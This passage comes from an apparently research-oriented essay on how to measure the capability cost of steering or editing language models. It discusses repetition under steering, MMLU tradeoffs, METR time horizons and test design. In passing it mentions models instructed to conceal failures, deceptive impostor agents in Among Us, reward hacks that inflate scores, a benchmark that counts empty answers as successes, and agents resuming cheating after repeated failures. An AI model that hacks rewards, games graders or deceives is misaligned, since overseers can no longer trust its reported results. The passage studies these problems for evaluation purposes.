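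An edit could make derailments more common without affecting ordinary runs. Suppose the share of runs that derail rises from 5% to 15%. Ten runs of each model would produce, on average, 0.5 and 1.5 derailments, a difference too small to detect with so few runs. Detecting it reliably would take about 140 runs per model. The average score would also be misleading, because it would fall slightly even though most runs were as good as before.

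### Repetition over five and ten turns

So far, the only evidence that an intervention's own side effects build up over time comes from conversations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.3-70B to conceal its failures or to be dismissive towards distressed users, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. They compared uniform steering, which changes every token equally, with two methods that, like capping, change only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary. One moves those tokens to a fixed target, and the other reflects them across the boundary.

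They tested honesty in 20 conversations of five turns and compassion in 40 conversations of ten turns, with a second copy of the model playing the user. They measured how often the steered model reused its earlier sentences and phrases. These measures rise in any conversation, because there is more and more earlier text to repeat, so Herbster and colleagues plotted unsteered conversations alongside. The part due to steering is

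build-up from steering = (rise over the steered conversation) − (rise over the unsteered one)

Repetition was highest under uniform steering and lowest under the mirror method, which stayed close to the honest, unsteered model in the honesty test. A separate measure, repetition within a single reply, gives the clearest sign of a build-up caused by steering because it doesn't rise automatically as the conversation grows. Under uniform steering towards compassion, it rose from about 4% to about 18% of four-word sequences by turn nine, but it remained stable under the mirror method. A judge model's coherence scores also fell over the ten turns under uniform steering but not under the other two methods.

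The order was different on MMLU, where the unsteered model scored 82.2%:

| Method | MMLU change, honesty | MMLU change, compassion | Repetition over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about −13 | about −7 | Most |
| Fixed target | −16 | −4 | Intermediate |
| Mirror | −3 | 0 | Least |

When steering towards honesty, the fixed-target method reduced MMLU scores the most but caused less repetition than uniform steering. Scores on this short benchmark showed problems with both methods, but ranking the two by those scores would have given the wrong answer about which was worse for a long conversation.

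Part of the build-up may be indirect, because a steered model reads its own repetitive replies and may imitate them, much as Sinha and colleagues' models imitated their own errors. Researchers could separate this from the vector's direct effect by starting with a conversation written by the unsteered model and testing only the steered model's next reply. Repetition is a fault of style, though, and these conversations involved no tools. The steering also mostly opposed an instruction in the prompt, not a disposition acquired in training.

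Herbster and colleagues also steered agents in *Among Us*, a multi-round game in which two impostors must deceive the other players. Making the impostors more honest raised the other players' share of wins from 49% to 95% with the fixed-target method and to 80% with the mirror method. They attribute this to honesty because, they say, neither method causes measurable capability loss. But the fixed-target method had lost 16 MMLU points with the same honesty vector, so some of its larger effect may have come from impostors playing worse. When a long task rewards the disposition being removed, its score can't separate the loss of that disposition from a loss of capability.

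### Time horizons as a measure of cost

METR's procedure comes closer to what a developer needs. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, averages the times of their successful attempts, and fits a curve of the agent's success against task length. Each evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks. Reviewers look for reward hacks, rescore the runs where they find them, and check that the model had enough tokens to finish. The check for hacks is essential when the edit removes hacking, because hacked runs counted as successes would inflate the original model's time horizon.

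A natural way to measure capability cost is to divide the edited model's horizon by the reference model's. In the worked example, this ratio is about 0.67. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had been doubling about every 131 days among models released since 2023. At that pace, losing a third of the horizon would undo about two and a half months of progress, but a single-step benchmark would show a loss of only half a point.

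Horizon estimates are very noisy, however. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. An edit could halve a model's horizon and leave it well inside such an interval. Much of this uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test, so comparing the original and edited models on the same tasks would cancel part of it.

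The tasks also have to be hard enough, because a strong model that solves nearly everything in a suite can lose ability without losing many points. In January, METR acknowledged that its suite had relatively few tasks the newest models could not do, and it later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

Horizon is hard to measure with other agent benchmarks. Chen and colleagues checked about fifteen well-known ones and found clear human completion times for each level of difficulty only in GAIA. They found none for SWE-bench, WebArena or OSWorld, so a drop in score on those benchmarks can't be converted into a loss of horizon. METR's tasks are unusually tidy, and agents do worse on messier ones, so even an unchanged horizon would be imperfect evidence about everyday work.

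### Running the test before and after

None of the agent experiments by Huang, Sun, Lin, Yu or Meek and their colleagues compared time horizons before and after a removal. Meek and colleagues' runs were long, but every task required only a single function, so the results can't show whether the capability loss from steering grows with task length.

A proper test would run the original model, the edited one and a random-edit control on the same tasks, with the same token limits and surrounding software. The software matters because, as Chen and colleagues note, better software lets the same model finish longer tasks. The tasks should range from well below the original's horizon to somewhat above it. Choosing tasks that the original solves only some of the time would be efficient, but the developer should identify them in separate runs. Otherwise some tasks will be included because the original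 got lucky on them, and its later results will look worse even though the model hasn't changed.

The graders also need checking. According to Chen and colleagues, τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes. An edited model that stopped answering could appear to improve on such a benchmark.

A paired comparison using about 170 tasks with six runs of each, roughly the size of METR's evaluation, could reliably detect an average drop of about 6 points if the edit harmed the tasks fairly evenly. This holds even if every task had a 50% chance of success. The gaps in the worked example average about 10 points across tasks of 10, 50, 100 and 200 steps, so a test of this size should detect a loss that single-step questions would probably miss. Testing three models would take about 3,000 runs.

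Reporting results by length would also help to identify the kind of damage. Suppose one edit makes an agent fail outright in 5% of runs, perhaps through a formatting fault at the start, while another causes the half-point loss at every step. The table gives the edited model's success rate as a share of the original's:

| Steps | Outright failure in 5% of runs | Half a point lost per step |
|---|---|---|
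| 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 50 | 95% | 78% |
| 100 | 95% | 60% |
| 200 | 95% | 36% |

On tasks of 10 steps, the two edits look identical. The first fault is minor and probably easy to fix, but the second makes the model much less useful for long tasks.

The residual also needs measuring late in the runs, because a disposition that is absent at the start may come back. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that when software summarises a long history to save space, it can drop the safety rules the agent received at the beginning. A written instruction, like the one OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 about goblins, could disappear in the same way. Summarising would not affect an edit to the weights, but the agent could still start cheating again after many failed attempts, when the incentive to cheat is strongest.
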